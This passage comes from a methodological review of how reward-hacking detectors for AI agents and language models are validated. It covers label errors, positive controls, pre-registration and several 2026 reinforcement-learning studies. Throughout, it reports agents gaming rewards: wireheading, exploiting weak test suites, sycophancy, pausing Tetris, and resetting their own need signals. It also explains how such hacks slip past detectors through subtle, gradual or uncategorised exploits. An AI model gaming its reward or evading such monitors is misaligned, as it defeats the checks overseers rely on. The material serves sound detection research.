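A reading of 50 episodes suggests that the rule missed many hacks. In 18.3% of the detector-labelled episodes, about 2,400, only one or two detectors fired, so the rule did not count them as hacking. The researchers read 50 of these at random and judged 24% to be noise and the rest to be either mixtures of several types of hacking or types that their categories did not cover. If the sample is representative, the rule left out about 1,800 hacks, compared with the roughly 3,100 episodes it counted. The true hacking rate could therefore be well above 23.7%, unless many of the counted episodes were false alarms.

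The expert labels are stronger evidence, but they have limits too. The three experts agreed with a kappa of 0.847, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.902 for wireheading, where an agent interferes with its own reward signal, and 0.756 for misaligned objectives, where the experts had to distinguish a wrong goal from poor play. High agreement also doesn't rule out hacks that all three experts missed.

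### What six runs with a planted weakness can support

Planting the weakness makes it easier to say what the agent is exploiting. Wang and colleagues trained a language model against a judge that was deliberately biased to give a bonus for particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. They tried each of these four biases on two datasets. In two of the eight settings the model never learned to exploit the bias, so labelling every run by its planted weakness would have produced two false positives.

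For the other six runs, the researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which a set share of high-scoring answers used the shortcut and the biased score exceeded the score without the bonus by a set amount. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common onset as the reference and reported the range. The range covered four steps in one run and 142 in another, where the model adopted the required format gradually.

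Wang and colleagues say these onsets are working definitions and should not be treated as absolute human ground truth. The score without the bonus also comes from a language model judge. If the agent had exploited another bias in that judge, this score would have risen and the hack would have looked like progress.

The detectors had access only to the training logs, not to the separate scores or the labels. The best version of the researchers' own detector, an AI agent that compares early and late answers, found all six onsets with a total error of 120 steps. The real onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478, and a timer set to any single step would have been off by at least 964 steps in total, so the detector was clearly using information in the logs.

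There were only six runs, so the ranking of the methods could easily change with others. Of the detector's 120 steps of error, 82 came from the run with the wide range, and its answer for that run was within the range. Claude Code with the Sonnet model, a general coding agent, had a total error of 269 steps but was closer than the detector on two of the six runs.

A detector that catches six out of six could still have a miss rate of up to 39%, by the same formula as for silent healthy runs. Even that limit assumes that the six different settings are a random sample from one population. The main comparison also leaves out the two runs that never hacked, so it gives no false alarm rate.

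### Positive controls, planted and natural

The six runs served as positive controls, cases where researchers know that the property is present and the detector should fire. A good positive control uses the same threshold and input as the main test. It should also be hard enough to test the detector, because a detector that catches an agent announcing that it is cheating may still miss a hack the agent doesn't mention.

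Planted cases are convenient because researchers know what to look for, but a detector that catches them may fail on natural ones. The detector may respond to traces of the planting, such as an instruction to misbehave or a trigger phrase. Planted hacks may also be more obvious than the ones agents discover, and researchers can only plant hacks they have thought of.

Akter and colleagues measured how much detection depends on the type of hack. Their stress test for language models changes an answer's format while keeping its content and checks whether the judge's score falls. It flags answers whose scores depend mainly on format, and it caught 76.4% of the hacks that relied on format. The researchers then built three sets of 150 hacks that work in any format.

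| Type of hack | Caught by the stress test | Caught by the combined detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on format | 76.4% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user to please them | 11.7% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 74.6% |

Someone who used only format hacks as positive controls would have expected the stress test to catch about three quarters of all hacks. The combined system did much better than the stress test on the other types because it also tracks whether the judge's scores still agree with human ratings.

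The same researchers tested their reinforcement learning detectors on three well-known incidents. The detectors flagged a boat that circled to collect checkpoints instead of finishing its race, a Tetris player that paused the game to avoid losing, and four of five physics exploits in a game of hide-and-seek. But the boat and the Tetris player are also examples in the list of categories the researchers based the detectors on. Catching these two shows that the detectors work on familiar hacks but gives little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

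Researchers can compare natural and prompted misbehaviour using MALT (2025), a dataset from METR, which evaluates AI agents. It contains natural transcripts, in which agents misbehaved without being told to; prompted transcripts, in which researchers asked for the misbehaviour; and benign transcripts. A study that uses such data should report detection rates separately for natural and prompted cases, at a threshold that gives the same false alarm rate on the benign transcripts.

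Pooling prompted and natural hacks can hide a serious failure. Suppose a test set has 900 prompted hacks and 100 natural ones, and a detector catches 95% of the prompted hacks but only 40% of the natural ones. Its overall detection rate is 89.5%, even though it misses most of the cases that matter in practice. The gap might mean the detector has learned to recognise the prompting, or that natural hacks are subtler. Researchers would have to read the missed cases to find out.

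### When the label is wrong and the detector is right

Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, found faulty labels by examining cases where a detector's confident prediction contradicted the label. They tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, on 44 benchmarks covering ten types of failure, including reward hacking, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). With one generic question per benchmark, Jev's median AUROC was 0.886 across the 31 benchmarks where that question applied.

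The disagreements revealed defective labels in three benchmarks. In one sycophancy test, the label recorded only whether the model's answer was wrong. When the researchers gave Jev the correct answers, its AUROC on this label rose from 0.540 to 0.941, so a detector of wrong answers would have looked like an excellent detector of sycophancy. The researchers also made a label for whether the model's answer had moved towards the user's suggestion, which is closer to what sycophancy means. On that label, giving Jev the correct answers lowered its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288.

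In four other benchmarks, all based on text adventure games, the label depended on the consequences of a choice, which Jev's input did not include. A miss there is therefore weak evidence of how well Jev judges what it can see. Guo and colleagues classified the remaining disagreements and attributed only 25% of them to errors by Jev.

Human labels give another check. On 1,360 responses to harmful requests, Jev and the benchmark's usual automatic scorer disagreed 116 times, and human annotators agreed with Jev in 49% of those cases. If researchers had assumed the automatic scorer was always right, they would have counted all 116 disagreements as errors by Jev, about 57 of them wrongly.

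Reading only the disagreements creates a bias, though. It finds the label errors that count against the detector but misses cases where the label and the detector are both wrong. Correcting only the errors found this way can only raise the detector's measured accuracy. To estimate how many shared errors remain, researchers also need to read a random sample of the cases where the label and the detector agree.

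Guo and colleagues also found a higher median AUROC on benchmarks with unvalidated labels (0.949) than on those with validated ones (0.872). They counted a label as validated if it followed directly from a known correct answer or if someone had checked the scorer against human judgments. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that weak labels inflate scores, but it is a good reason to report how the labels were checked along with the AUROC.

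### A procedure for reading the errors

Reading cases can correct the labels and explain the errors, but only if the readers don't start from the detector's answer. A workable procedure is:

1. Write down what counts as the property before opening any cases, and allow "unclear" as an answer.
2. Collect every false alarm and every miss according to the current labels. Add the cases closest to the threshold on both sides, a random sample of silent cases, and a random sample of alarms that match the labels.
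3. Remove the scores, alarms and old labels, mix the cases together, and give them to at least two readers who work separately.
4. Compare the readers' answers with one another before comparing them with the old labels and the detector.
5. Sort the errors by cause and count each cause. Separate wrong labels and missing information from genuine mistakes by the detector.
6. Report the detector's results with both the old and the corrected labels.
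7. Test any repair on new runs.

If there are no labels yet, the readers should go through every alarm, since they can't tell in advance which ones are false.

Cases near the threshold deserve attention because errors tend to be concentrated there. When Guo and colleagues kept only the half of Jev's decisions with probabilities furthest from 0.5, median accuracy rose from 0.793 to 0.933. The episodes in which only one or two of Akter and colleagues' detectors fired were similar near-threshold cases. But because researchers choose these cases for their difficulty, adding them to the random sample would bias the estimate of how many hacks the detector missed.

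### What the silent cases can hide

Suppose a detector flags 50 of 1,000 episodes and readers confirm that 40 of them are hacks. Its precision is 80%. Its detection rate, which many papers call recall, also depends on how many hacks are among the 950 unflagged episodes. If nobody reads any of those, researchers can't estimate the detection rate.

Suppose readers check 100 of the silent episodes at random and find no hacks. The formula for zero alarms on healthy runs gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of 2.95% of the silent episodes being hacks. That is about 28 episodes, so the detection rate could be as low as 40/(40 + 28), or 59%.

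| Silent episodes read | Hacks found | Misses still possible | Lowest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 28 | 59% |
| 100 | 1 | 44 | 48% |
| 300 | 0 | 9 | 81% |

Finding one hack in the sample of 100 lowers the bound to 48%. To show that the detector catches at least 80% of the hacks, readers would have to check nearly 300 silent episodes without finding a hack. These figures apply only to the 1,000 episodes in the example, and they assume the readers recognise every hack they see. A claim about new agents would also need enough independent runs.

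Even with several detectors, someone still has to read a sample of the solutions that none of them flagged. *EvilGenie* has three ways to catch a hack, and reading every solution flagged by at least one would show which alarms were right. But it would miss any hack that got past all three. Another detector might catch some of these hacks, but only reading unflagged solutions would show how many remain.

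### Sorting errors by cause

Akter and colleagues' results imply about 100 false alarms and 84 misses in the expert-labelled episodes. They read 50 of each and identified causes that the overall rates don't show. The table gives the main ones.

| Error | Cause | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A new but legitimate strategy | 42% |
| False alarm | Random variation in the reward | 28% |
| False alarm | Poor play without any exploit | 18% |
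| Miss | A hack too subtle for the threshold | 38% |
| Miss | An exploit outside the researchers' categories | 26% |
| Miss | A change too gradual for the detector's time window | 22% |

One false alarm came from a simulated running robot that tried moving backwards early in training. The strange movements triggered the detector, but they eventually led to a 12% gain in energy efficiency. One miss came from a recommendation system that drifted towards clickbait. The detector's measure of the gap between reward and true success reached 0.24, below the threshold of 0.30.

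The causes call for different remedies. A lower threshold would have caught the recommendation system, but it would probably also flag more agents trying legitimate new strategies. It may not help detect exploits that don't affect the quantities the detectors measure. The false alarms also suggest better negative controls, such as honest agents early in training or in environments with noisy rewards.

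For future work, Akter and colleagues suggest using different thresholds early and late in training, and comparing agents with a baseline that follows slow changes. New runs that test these ideas should include negative controls, since a change that catches more hacks can also bring back false alarms.

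## How does a pre-registered test differ from tuning after the fact?

Akter and colleagues could test their idea of separate thresholds for early and late training in two ways. They could adjust the thresholds on the same episodes until most of the errors disappeared, but then the scores would rise whether or not the idea was sound. Or they could fix the thresholds and write down which score would count as a failure before training new agents, so that the test could show the idea was wrong.

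### What could have happened

Suppose two teams each report a detector that fires on all five hacking runs and on none of five honest runs, at a threshold of 0.62. The first team chose its signal and threshold using earlier runs, announced that a single error would count as failure, and then trained the ten runs. The second team trained its ten runs first, then searched 50 signals for one with a threshold that made no errors.

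The two published results look the same. But if the first team's signal had been worthless, the team would almost certainly have had to report a failure. The second team would have dropped a worthless signal and tried the next, so it would have reported a failure only if all 50 signals had failed.

*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) uses Mayo and Spanos's definition of a *severe* test. A hypothesis passes such a test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have given a worse result had the hypothesis been false. Both teams' data agree with their hypothesis, but only the first team's test would very probably have given a worse result if the hypothesis were false. Readers can't tell this from the ten scores, because it depends on what each team would have done with other scores, but a dated plan lets them check.

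### Counting the tries

As explained earlier, a worthless signal ranks all five hacking runs above all five honest ones with probability 1/252. If researchers accept either direction, the chance of a perfect result doubles to 2/252, or 0.8%. For *k* independent signals, the chance that at least one separates the runs perfectly is

1 − (1 − 2/252)^*k*

| Worthless signals tried | Chance of a perfect AUROC | Chance of an AUROC of at least 0.92 |
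|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 28% |
| 50 | 33% | 80% |
| 200 | 80% | 99.8% |

The second team therefore had a 33% chance of a perfect result even if all 50 signals were worthless. The first team had fixed the direction and the threshold, so its chance was at most 1 in 252. Suppose a real detector would produce this result 90% of the time, and before seeing the results, a reader gives each team's claim a 20% chance of being true. Afterward, the reader should give the first team's claim about a 98% chance and the second team's about 41%.

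More runs also reduce the risk. With ten runs of each kind, the chance that at least one of 50 worthless signals separates the two kinds perfectly is 0.05%.

Researchers also make many choices besides the signal, and each can give a failed detector another try.

| Choice | How a second try can rescue the result |
|---|---|
| Feature | Use the size of a signal instead of its growth |
| Layer | Read the network's activity a few layers later |
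| Time window | Start after the steps that caused false alarms |
| Threshold | Move it just above the highest honest run |
| Metric | Report the AUROC if the false alarm rate looks bad |
| Excluded runs | Drop a misclassified run as unstable |
| Checkpoint | Score the agents at the point where the groups differ most |
| Stopping point | Stop adding seeds once the result looks good |

Two options for each choice already give 256 versions of the analysis, although many of them overlap.

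Choosing an analysis after seeing the data can make a false positive more likely, even if researchers run only one analysis. Suppose they look at a plot, see that the two groups differ after step 10,000, and start the time window there. With other data they would have chosen another window, so the chance of a false positive depends on all the windows they might have picked.

*Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity* reviews research on a change in the brain's electrical activity that follows a mistake. Across 202 studies, researchers combined the time window, baseline, electrodes and method of measurement in 179 different ways. A researcher who wanted to pick a combination for its result would have had many defensible options, though the count doesn't show that anyone did so.

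*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) measures how much such options can change a conclusion. The experiment tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of it by combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the true answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1.

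A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all show human-like anchoring and present them as evidence that the effect is general. Their agreement would look like a robustness check, even though the researcher had selected these results from thousands, most of which show something different.

### Cheap analysis and expensive runs

Vaccaro argues that behavioural experiments on AI agents are especially vulnerable because they involve many choices and cost little to run. Experiments on people also involve many choices, but recruiting participants for another attempt takes time and money. In detector research, training another agent can be expensive, but scoring existing logs with another feature or window takes seconds, so most unreported tries are likely to occur in the analysis.

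AI agents can now run these analyses themselves. Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same American health survey in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no connection. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second found no association, with a p-value of 0.855.

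The two agents' estimates differ less than their conclusions do. In the same units, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent got its null result from a much less precise analysis. A team that wants its negative controls to look clean can get a similar null result by testing very few of them.

Fa and Culjak propose that researchers use the same agents to attack their own claims, and that a result should count as incomplete without the best attempt to refute it. They add that further analysis of old data can't replace an experiment that distinguishes between explanations. Such experiments are often slow in biology, but detector researchers can get new evidence more easily by training more agents.

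### What a registration has to contain

A registration is useful only if it leaves little room for choice. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, quotes a demanding ideal in which the plan describes every step from hypothesis to final report, allows only one reading of each step, and rules out additional steps. The table shows entries a team might write for a detector of hacking in the camera game described earlier.

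| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| The property and its label | A run is a hacking run if the agent blocks the camera and scores twice in at least half of 1,000 test episodes, and an honest run if it does so in fewer than 5%; other runs are unclear |
| Configurations and seeds | One named configuration; train seeds from 201 upwards until there are ten hacking and ten honest runs, or 60 runs in total |
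| Code and threshold | The exact version of the detector program, with an alarm above 0.62 |
| Controls and their limits | Ten agents trained with the exploit removed, with at most one alarm |
| Failure rule | Fewer than eight alarms on the hacking runs, more than one on the honest runs, or a control over its limit |
| Crashed runs | Restart once with the same seed; report any second crash and show the result with that run counted as an error |
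| Amendments | A dated entry with the reason and a statement of who had seen which outcomes; the original analysis still appears |

The team can calculate how severe this test is before training anything. A detector that fires equally often on hacking and honest runs would pass the first two parts of the failure rule less than once in 1,000 attempts, whatever its alarm rate. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would pass them 85% of the time. The control limit lowers that to 78%, because even a good detector may raise two false alarms in ten controls. If the team finds a 22% risk of rejecting a good detector too high, it should change the rule or plan more runs before training starts.

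The rule for crashed runs matters because crashes may be related to the property the detector is meant to detect. If agents that exploit the game also tend to crash the simulator, dropping crashed runs removes hacking cases that the detector might have missed.

Vaccaro's template adds details for experiments that use a language model. Researchers record every prompt word for word and the exact model version, since a provider can change which model a name such as "GPT-4" refers to. If a language model judges the responses, they also fix its version and prompt, and say what they will do if it refuses to answer. They disclose the pilot work too, including how many prompts they tried. Trying fifteen prompts is normal when designing an experiment, but readers need to know about it because the team may have kept the one that gave the expected result.

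A plan can also include decisions that depend on early results. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers switch to harder questions from a backup set if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. This is legitimate because they wrote down the condition and the switch beforehand.

Readers must also be able to trust that the plan was written before the results were known. On a registration template from the Center for Open Science, researchers state how much they already know about the data, and the strictest answer is that no data exist yet. In detector tests, that answer could be false without anyone else knowing. Runs can be fully reproducible, so a team could secretly train seeds 201 to 260, look at the outcomes and then register the same seeds as new. The team can rule this out by registering a rule that derives the seeds from a public random number published after registration.

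*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) suggests a similar safeguard for research that uses language models to produce or label data. Researchers register the analysis first, then run the confirmatory test on the next model released, which they can't have tried in advance.

### Near misses and impossible tests

İşcan's study is an example of using registered thresholds, although it involves no reinforcement learning. It tested a prompt that tells a language model to follow the philosopher Karl Popper by trying to refute its own ideas when writing programs. İşcan committed the hypotheses and thresholds to a code repository before collecting the corresponding data.

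One prediction was that a small model's success rate would rise by at least 20 percentage points if it had eight attempts at each problem instead of one. The rise was 19.51 points, and İşcan recorded the prediction as not met. Someone choosing the threshold afterwards could have picked 15 and reported a success. The 95% interval ran from 13.4 to 26.2 points, so the result is weak evidence about whether the true gain is above or below 20.

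A second prediction could not have come true. The prompt was predicted to raise a stronger model's success rate by 5 points, but that model already solved 155 of 163 problems without it, so even a perfect score would have been only 4.9 points higher. Failing this test is therefore no evidence against the prompt, and İşcan interprets the result as a limit of the benchmark. The same problem arises if researchers require a detector to beat a timer by 5 points when the timer already catches 97% of failures.

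The prompt was also supposed to help the small model at least 5 points more than an ordinary prompt of the same length. It helped 2.4 points more, with an interval from −4.3 to 9.2. The estimate misses the target, but the interval includes both 5 points and zero. A failure rule should therefore have a third outcome, "undecided", defined narrowly enough that researchers can't apply it to every disappointing result.

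The registered tests also corrected an early impression that the Popperian prompt gave the stronger model a large gain. In a pilot with seven problems, the model solved one more problem with the prompt, which raised its success rate by 14 points. On the 163 problems in the registered tests, it again solved one more, a gain of 0.6 points.

### A registered test can still be weak

Registering a test doesn't make it harder to pass. Suppose a team predicts only that its detector will fire more often on ten hacking runs than on ten honest ones. A detector that fires at random, with a 50% chance on each run, would pass 41% of the time. Even if a real detector always passed, the likelihood ratio for a pass would be only about 2.4, so the team could follow its plan and still produce little evidence.

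Maziarz's main criticism is that, across whole fields of research, even ideal plans would not end the replication crisis, in which many published findings fail when other researchers repeat the study. Scientists have an incentive to report something new, and results often depend on small design choices, so different teams can register different designs in the hope of a publishable result. He calls this *pre-hacking*. If 20 teams each test a treatment that does nothing, on average one will find an effect that is significant at the 5% level, even though every team followed its plan.

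Experienced researchers may also know which design will flatter their idea. Maziarz gives the example of older antihistamines, whose side effects are noticeable enough that patients in a trial against a sugar pill may be able to tell which they have received. A placebo that causes a dry mouth would make the comparison harder and could shrink the measured benefit. A detector team can similarly flatter its detector by registering random policies as its only negative controls.

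Pre-hacking doesn't weaken a severe test of one detector, but it matters to readers who see only the successes. Public registrations help because readers can count the failures too. Maziarz doubts that counting is enough, since differences in design can make results vary more than chance alone would. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of models, prompts and settings, and the rule for combining the results. Detector researchers could also have several teams test the same frozen program, so that the detector is the same for every team.

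### Plans that researchers don't follow

In practice, many researchers depart from their plans. Clayson, Carbine and colleagues examined registered studies of electrical activity in the brain in *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*. As The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports, they found 385 registrations, of which 92 had led to published papers. Only 15 of those papers, or 16%, fully followed the plan. On average, the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered. Clayson thinks busy researchers may not bother to report small changes they expect to be harmless, and doesn't attribute the departures to fraud.

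Other fields have similar problems:

- Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 psychology papers that carried a badge for pre-registration. Two had no deviations from the plan, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. (Maziarz reports that only 7% deviated, but 7% is the share that did not.)
- *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (2025) found deviations in all 100 registered meta-analyses it covered, with a median of nine per study, eight of them undisclosed.
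- Poole et al. (2024), in *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, found that 28% of the papers they sampled followed their analysis plan or disclosed every deviation.

These figures count departures from the plan, which need not have biased the results. Evidence on the results themselves is mixed. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reports that 21 of 26 registered studies (81%) found a significant effect, compared with 475 of 489 unregistered ones (97%), but researchers who choose to register may also differ in other ways. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 registered psychology studies with 193 related studies and found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects in the registered studies. Vaccaro cites this comparison as evidence that registration is working, although it found no difference on either point.

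A registration is poor evidence of a sound study unless someone has compared it with the paper. Detector researchers can make that comparison easier than psychologists can, because they can write much of their plan as a program. If they publish the frozen code, the seed rule and the raw logs, anyone can run the registered analysis and see whether it gives the reported score. Readers would still need to check the steps outside the program, such as how people labelled unclear episodes.

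Changing the plan sometimes improves a study, for example when researchers discover a bug in the detector or find that the exploit they planned to test no longer works. Maziarz describes a dispute over whether registration still helps readers judge a test's severity after such changes. Lakens accepts deviations that make the conclusions more valid, while Rubin argues that registration helps readers judge severity only if researchers allow no deviations. Publishing the original analysis next to the amended one partly answers Rubin's objection, since readers can judge the severity of the first and treat the second as a new idea. If a bug makes the original score meaningless, researchers need new runs to test the detector.

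### Would a fresh held-out test be enough?

Machine learning researchers can already prevent tuning on the test data by keeping the data hidden. If an outside group trains the agents, keeps the labels secret and lets each team submit one detector, nobody can tune a detector to those runs. These rules give most of the protection that pre-registration would, especially if the group also fixes the metric in advance and publishes every score.

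Without such rules, a team that uses fresh seeds can still decide how to treat the result after seeing it. Suppose its detector gets an AUROC of 0.74 on new runs and raises alarms on three of ten controls. The team could call this a success because 0.74 is above chance, switch to a metric that looks better, or decide not to publish. Fresh runs keep the test outcomes from influencing the detector, but the team also needs a registered failure rule to keep them from influencing the verdict. Adding the rule takes little extra work for a team that is already doing fresh runs.

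As Vaccaro points out, publishing the code afterwards lets other researchers reproduce the final analysis, but they can't see the versions the team tried and abandoned.

### When tuning is legitimate

Finding a useful detector requires exploring data. Pre-registration applies only to the test that comes afterwards, so researchers can still tune the detector on exploration and calibration runs.

A team may tune a detector after it has failed a registered test, as long as they report the failure in the paper. If they can't do new runs for the revised detector, they can publish it as a hypothesis for others to test.

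A useful report of tuning gives the number of signals and settings the team tried, including those it abandoned, and the runs it used to compare them. If the search is automated, the team can rerun it on shuffled labels and report how often it scores as well by chance. The report should also show the spread of scores across all reasonable versions of the detector, because a detector that works with only one window and one layer is more likely to be a fluke than one that works with most of them. The second team in the example could accurately report that the best of 50 signals separated ten runs perfectly, that such a search would do this about a third of the time if all the signals were worthless, and that nobody has yet tested that signal on new agents.

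## What happened in reinforcement learning studies that fixed their predictions in advance?

Four reinforcement learning studies from 2026 recorded predictions before training the agents used to test them. Only one made predictions about individual training runs, as an early-warning detector does. The main tests in the other three were about rewards and the programs that award them.

| Study | Main question | Does it test a detector? |
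|---|---|---|
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Does training on weak tests harm a model? | Mainly no, though a side study tests language models as judges of code |
| *Audit Where Hacks Pay* | How should researchers spend a limited number of strong checks? | Partly, since it predicts which runs will keep hacking |
| *Satisfied, Not Solving* | Can an agent exploit a reward with an upper limit? | No |
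| *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* | Does a reward found by automatic search transfer to new tasks and resist tampering? | No |

### How a reader can check the date of a plan

A plan protects against tuning only if it was written before the results. Researchers can fix its text with a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and for modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash. Researchers can therefore publish the hash, keep the plan private, and later prove that they haven't altered it.

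A hash contains no date, however. Someone could write a plan after seeing the results, calculate its hash and claim an earlier lock time. To rule this out, someone else has to record the hash or the file when it is created. This can be a registry, a timestamping service or a public code-hosting site that logs when it receives files. Version-control software, which saves successive versions of a project, also dates each version, but it takes the date from the author's own computer.

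Even an outside timestamp doesn't rule out the secret training runs described earlier.

### Does training on weak tests harm a model?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check called a verifier decides whether an answer earns reward. For programming tasks, the verifier is usually a set of tests, and a weak set accepts some wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) asked whether rewarding these false positives makes a model worse at programming.

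Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small language model for code, on 250 short Python tasks. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in one group of runs and from a separate set of about 105 tests per task in the other. Both groups used the same tasks, seeds, settings and number of steps, so Zhang could attribute a difference between them to the tests. Each group had five seeds, and Zhang repeated the design with two other small models, for a total of 30 runs.

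A small study can miss a real difference, so a failure to find harm would have been weak evidence. Zhang therefore registered a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data can reject the assumption that weak tests reduce performance by at least 1.5 percentage points. On 292 new tasks, the Qwen agents trained on weak tests were 0.20 points behind the comparison agents, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on that loss was 0.75, so the test rejected a loss of 1.5 points or more. An equivalence test would also have to reject a gain of that size. The 90% interval for the loss, from −0.42 to 0.74, would satisfy both requirements, but Zhang registered only the one-sided test. Zhang also warns that five seeds can't reliably detect gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

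The registered verdict of "benign" also required that the share of rewarded programs failing the larger tests show no trend during training. Qwen met this condition. With the second model, deepseek-coder-1.3b, the share fell and the interval excluded zero, so the rule gave a verdict of "mixed", even though the change was in the harmless direction. Zhang kept that verdict.

Before training, Zhang also audited the tasks by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted where false positives would earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 tasks, and 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. The prediction also held for the other two models. However, the audit ranks tasks rather than agents, and it uses the same starting model and the same two sets of tests as the outcome it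 predicts. The result mainly shows that the model's typical mistakes changed little in 400 steps.

A registered continuation trained 12 new agents for 800 steps and found no increase in these false positives. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-1B, the third model, where the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

The plan went through three versions. The first required a manual check of 24 supposed false positives before training could start. Eight of the verdicts depended on properties of the tests rather than errors by the scoring program, so Zhang voided the check. A replacement check also failed, after evidence overturned 6 of 20 programs labelled wrong. Zhang reports having seen no outcomes at either point. The second version replaced sampling with an audit of all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the Qwen runs. As the audit uncovered more faults in the tests,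 the share of genuinely wrong programs fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%.

An unregistered comparison could also have been reported as a main result. On new tasks that the audit marked as leaky, the Qwen agents trained on weak tests did 1.6 points worse, and the difference had the same sign in all five seeds. Zhang labelled this exploratory and compared it with 106 reasonable versions of the analysis, which gave adjusted p-values between 0.09 and 0.39. With deepseek-coder, the difference had the opposite sign.

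Zhang's side study tested language models as detectors. They had to separate false positives from correct programs without running the code, and Zhang fixed the procedure in advance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.89 on programs written by the two smaller replication models, while code length alone reached 0.67 and 0.63. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUROC was only 0.62 on false positives it had written itself, but those were different programs and may have been harder to judge. In a registered follow-up, two models judged each other's programs as well as their own, and the verdict was "unresolved".

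### Predicting which runs will keep hacking

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied training with two verifiers, a weak one that checks every answer and a strong one that takes too many resources to use on all of them. A hack is an answer that passes the weak check and would fail the strong one.

The training method samples a group of answers to each prompt. It gives each answer an *advantage*, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average, and makes answers with positive advantages more likely. An uncaught hack gains most when few other answers in its group pass, so Li and colleagues use the strong checks on the groups with the fewest passes. They set the reward for a caught hack as far below the reward for a failure as the reward for a pass is above it. On programming problems from LeetCode, the reward is 3.5 for a pass, 0.5 for a failure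 and −2.5 for a caught hack.

To predict a run's outcome, they applied its audit rule to about 1,000 prompts at the starting checkpoint, without training, and calculated

*J* = Σ over groups of (1/*K*) Σ over hacks of *A*

where *K* is the number of answers in a group and *A* is a hack's advantage. If *J* is negative, training should push against hacking. They then predicted that fewer than 2% of answers would be hacks in the last ten of 40 training steps. If *J* is positive, they predicted a hacking rate of at least 10%.

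They recorded this prediction for 16 runs before starting them, and 13 predictions held.

| Prediction | Runs | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking below 2% | 12 | 10 |
| Hacking at 10% or more | 4 | 3 |

The three misses ended at 2.19%, 3.44% and 7.9%, between the two thresholds and closer to the predicted one. Without thresholds fixed in advance, a researcher could easily have counted 2.19% as suppression.

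Li and colleagues predicted 13 of the 16 runs correctly, but always predicting suppression would have been right for 10. They acknowledge that they did not compare their predictions with a simple baseline. Some of the runs also repeat the same audit rule with another seed, so they are not 16 separate tests. Most of the variation comes from the audit rule, the number of checks and the size of the penalty. *J* is therefore mainly a way to compare training recipes, whereas Bu and colleagues' detector for exploding reward estimates had to rank runs that differed only in their seed.

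The study's overall figure of 33 correct predictions in 39 runs includes 23 runs with no prediction on record. It also leaves out a registered continuation of the run that ended at 7.9%. For that continuation, a new calculation of *J* predicted less than 10% hacking, but the rate rose to 40.5%.

The clearest failure was a registered pilot of a new audit rule. If *J* measures the push against hacking, a rule that makes *J* more negative should suppress hacking better. The new rule did make *J* more negative throughout training, but hacking ended at 47.8%, compared with 31.3% under the original rule. Li and colleagues could not identify the cause because their attempt to trace it gave different answers under different sampling methods. They concluded that the sign of *J* is useful but that its size cannot be used to rank audit rules. If they had developed the new rule only in simulations, without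 a registered training run, they would have had good reason to present it as an improvement.

They also compared checking whole groups with checking single answers, and ran this comparison twice. The first attempt used three seeds with 16 prompts per step and gave differences of −4.2, −0.4 and +3.0 points, which varied too much to settle which worked better. They then registered a version with 32 prompts, which gave an average difference of +1.2 points with a p-value of 0.21, and reported both attempts.

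### Can an agent exploit a reward with an upper limit?

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested the idea that an upper limit on reward protects against wireheading, because an agent that tampers with its reward signal can then gain only a fixed amount. The test used a grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

The agent has three simulated needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that grows over time and falls when the matching event occurs. At each step, the agent receives the task reward plus an extra reward equal to the fall in the sum of the squared needs. Over an episode the intermediate values cancel, so the extra rewards add up to the starting sum minus the final one. All three needs start at 0.5, so no policy can collect more than 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, in extra reward per episode.

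Metoyer then added an action that resets the needs to zero. With this action, agents learned the task on 2 of 80 seeds, compared with 71 of 80 on the same seeds without it. On a second task, they learned on 0 of 20 seeds with the action and 20 of 20 without it. A calculation made afterwards showed that on each of 200 layouts per task, at least one way of solving the task earned more than 0.75. The agents therefore failed even though the reward favoured solving the tasks.

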